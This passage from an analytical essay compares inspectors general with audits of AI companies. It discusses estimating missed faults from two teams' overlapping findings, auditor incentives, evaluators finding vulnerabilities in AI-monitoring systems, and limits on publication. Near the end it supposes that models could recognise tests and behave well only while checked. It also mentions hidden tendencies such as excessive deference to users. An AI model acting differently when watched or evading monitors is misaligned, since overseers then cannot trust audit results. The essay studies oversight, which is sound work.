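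Teams with different methods can cause the opposite error. In AuditBench, the auditor found a tendency to defer too much to users in 17 of 64 investigations by conversation alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri's records. It found a hidden concern with animal welfare in 60 investigations by conversation alone and in 37 with Petri's records. Two teams that specialize like this would share few findings, so the formula would overestimate the total. Small changes in the number of shared faults also change the estimate considerably. In the first example, the estimated total would be 45 if the two teams had shared 4 faults instead of 6, and about 23 if they had shared 8.

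When two teams examine the same system independently, the overlap in their findings can be used to estimate how much both missed. Current arrangements aren't designed for this comparison. OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a different focus, which lets them cover more ground but leaves few shared findings to count. Having two of them examine the same system separately would cost more, and managers might see the shared findings as wasted effort.

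### Whether the incentives of inspectors general would recur

One view is that company auditors, like IGs, would drift toward checking compliance because rules are easy to check and completed audits are easy to count. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, meaning who can approve or stop a release. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive. Model audits cost the most, need scarce specialists and can delay a release, and their results go out of date fastest. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a unit that audited one model a year would miss about two releases in three.

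A manager who wants a good audit record and an on-time release would therefore prefer auditors to examine committee minutes. Illinois will add required compliance audits from 2028, much as Congress added to the work IGs must do. Teams might also learn to avoid whatever auditors check most closely, as purchasing officers did in Chile. They could do this by keeping a model in internal use for months instead of releasing it.

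The other view is that a company can choose its auditors and what it rewards them for. IG offices employ mostly auditors and investigators and few computer specialists, while outside evaluators of AI companies are largely technical researchers. Gomez and colleagues found that these evaluators have so far mostly tested for specific dangers, and found little evidence that anyone checks governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

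Outsiders with technical skills and access do find technical weaknesses. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research also found vulnerabilities in a three-week pilot at OpenAI. It adds that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. These exercises are good evidence that a small team can find such faults quickly, but they don't show how many the researchers missed.

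They also had a narrow task, whereas a permanent unit would have to cover the whole company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His firm sells security services, but the small headcount supports his point. A unit this small will have to leave most things unexamined, so its choice of subject matters even more than an IG's.

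Hiring technical people also doesn't protect them from pressure. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that runs a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic will pay directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A firm that hopes to sell consulting to the company it evaluates may be more willing to report a missing form than an unsafe product.

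A company's one clear advantage over an agency is that its board can reward auditors for something better than dollars or the number of findings, such as how many planted technical faults they find. A board that instead tracks the percentage of findings closed will give its auditors the same incentive to recommend training courses that GAO and IG auditors have.

### Where the comparison with agencies fails

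Congress doesn't make money when an agency ignores its IG, but shareholders may profit when a company releases a model early. The board they elect has a reason to listen to the executives. Boards also have trouble acting on what they know. In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and some of them had to resign after an outcry. Schuett doubts that anyone can tell whether an internal audit function would have changed this. It might have given the directors better evidence, but not more support among employees and investors.

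Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and it can request an outside review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, although METR later reviewed two sections of that report in October and November.

An IG's reports normally become public, which lets outsiders press an agency that won't act. A company's internal audits usually stay with its managers and board. Evaluators' rights to publish vary widely. METR may publish its findings about Anthropic without approval. Anthropic may make limited redactions, but METR may explain what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its permission to publish. In the pilot at OpenAI, the company received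 a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary.

Under OpenAI's November agreements, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from rumors, but it also makes the most useful tips harder to publish, since an employee often knows about a fault long before an outsider can prove it.

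Employees may still hesitate to talk. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees will think about these dismissals before speaking to an evaluator. An IG's sources can also suffer retaliation, but an IG can compel an agency to hand over records, while an evaluator under a voluntary contract can only complain or leave.

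An AI company has one advantage over an agency, which is that it can copy a model and test the copy thousands of times without affecting customers. The AuditBench experiment needed nearly 900 investigations for each set of tools, and a hospital can't rerun its waiting list that many times to look for faults. Detection rates are therefore much easier to measure for faults in models than for failures in public programs.

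But a model's behavior may change during an audit. Schuett warns that tests would become unreliable if models learned to recognize them and behaved well only while being checked. The hospital's scheduling software, by contrast, would drop the same requests whether or not an auditor was present. An official can also behave differently for auditors, but records of earlier conduct will usually remain. Auditors of AI models might likewise find a difference by comparing records with test results, provided that the company kept the records and the auditors are allowed to read them. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models instead mistook real companies for part of a test.
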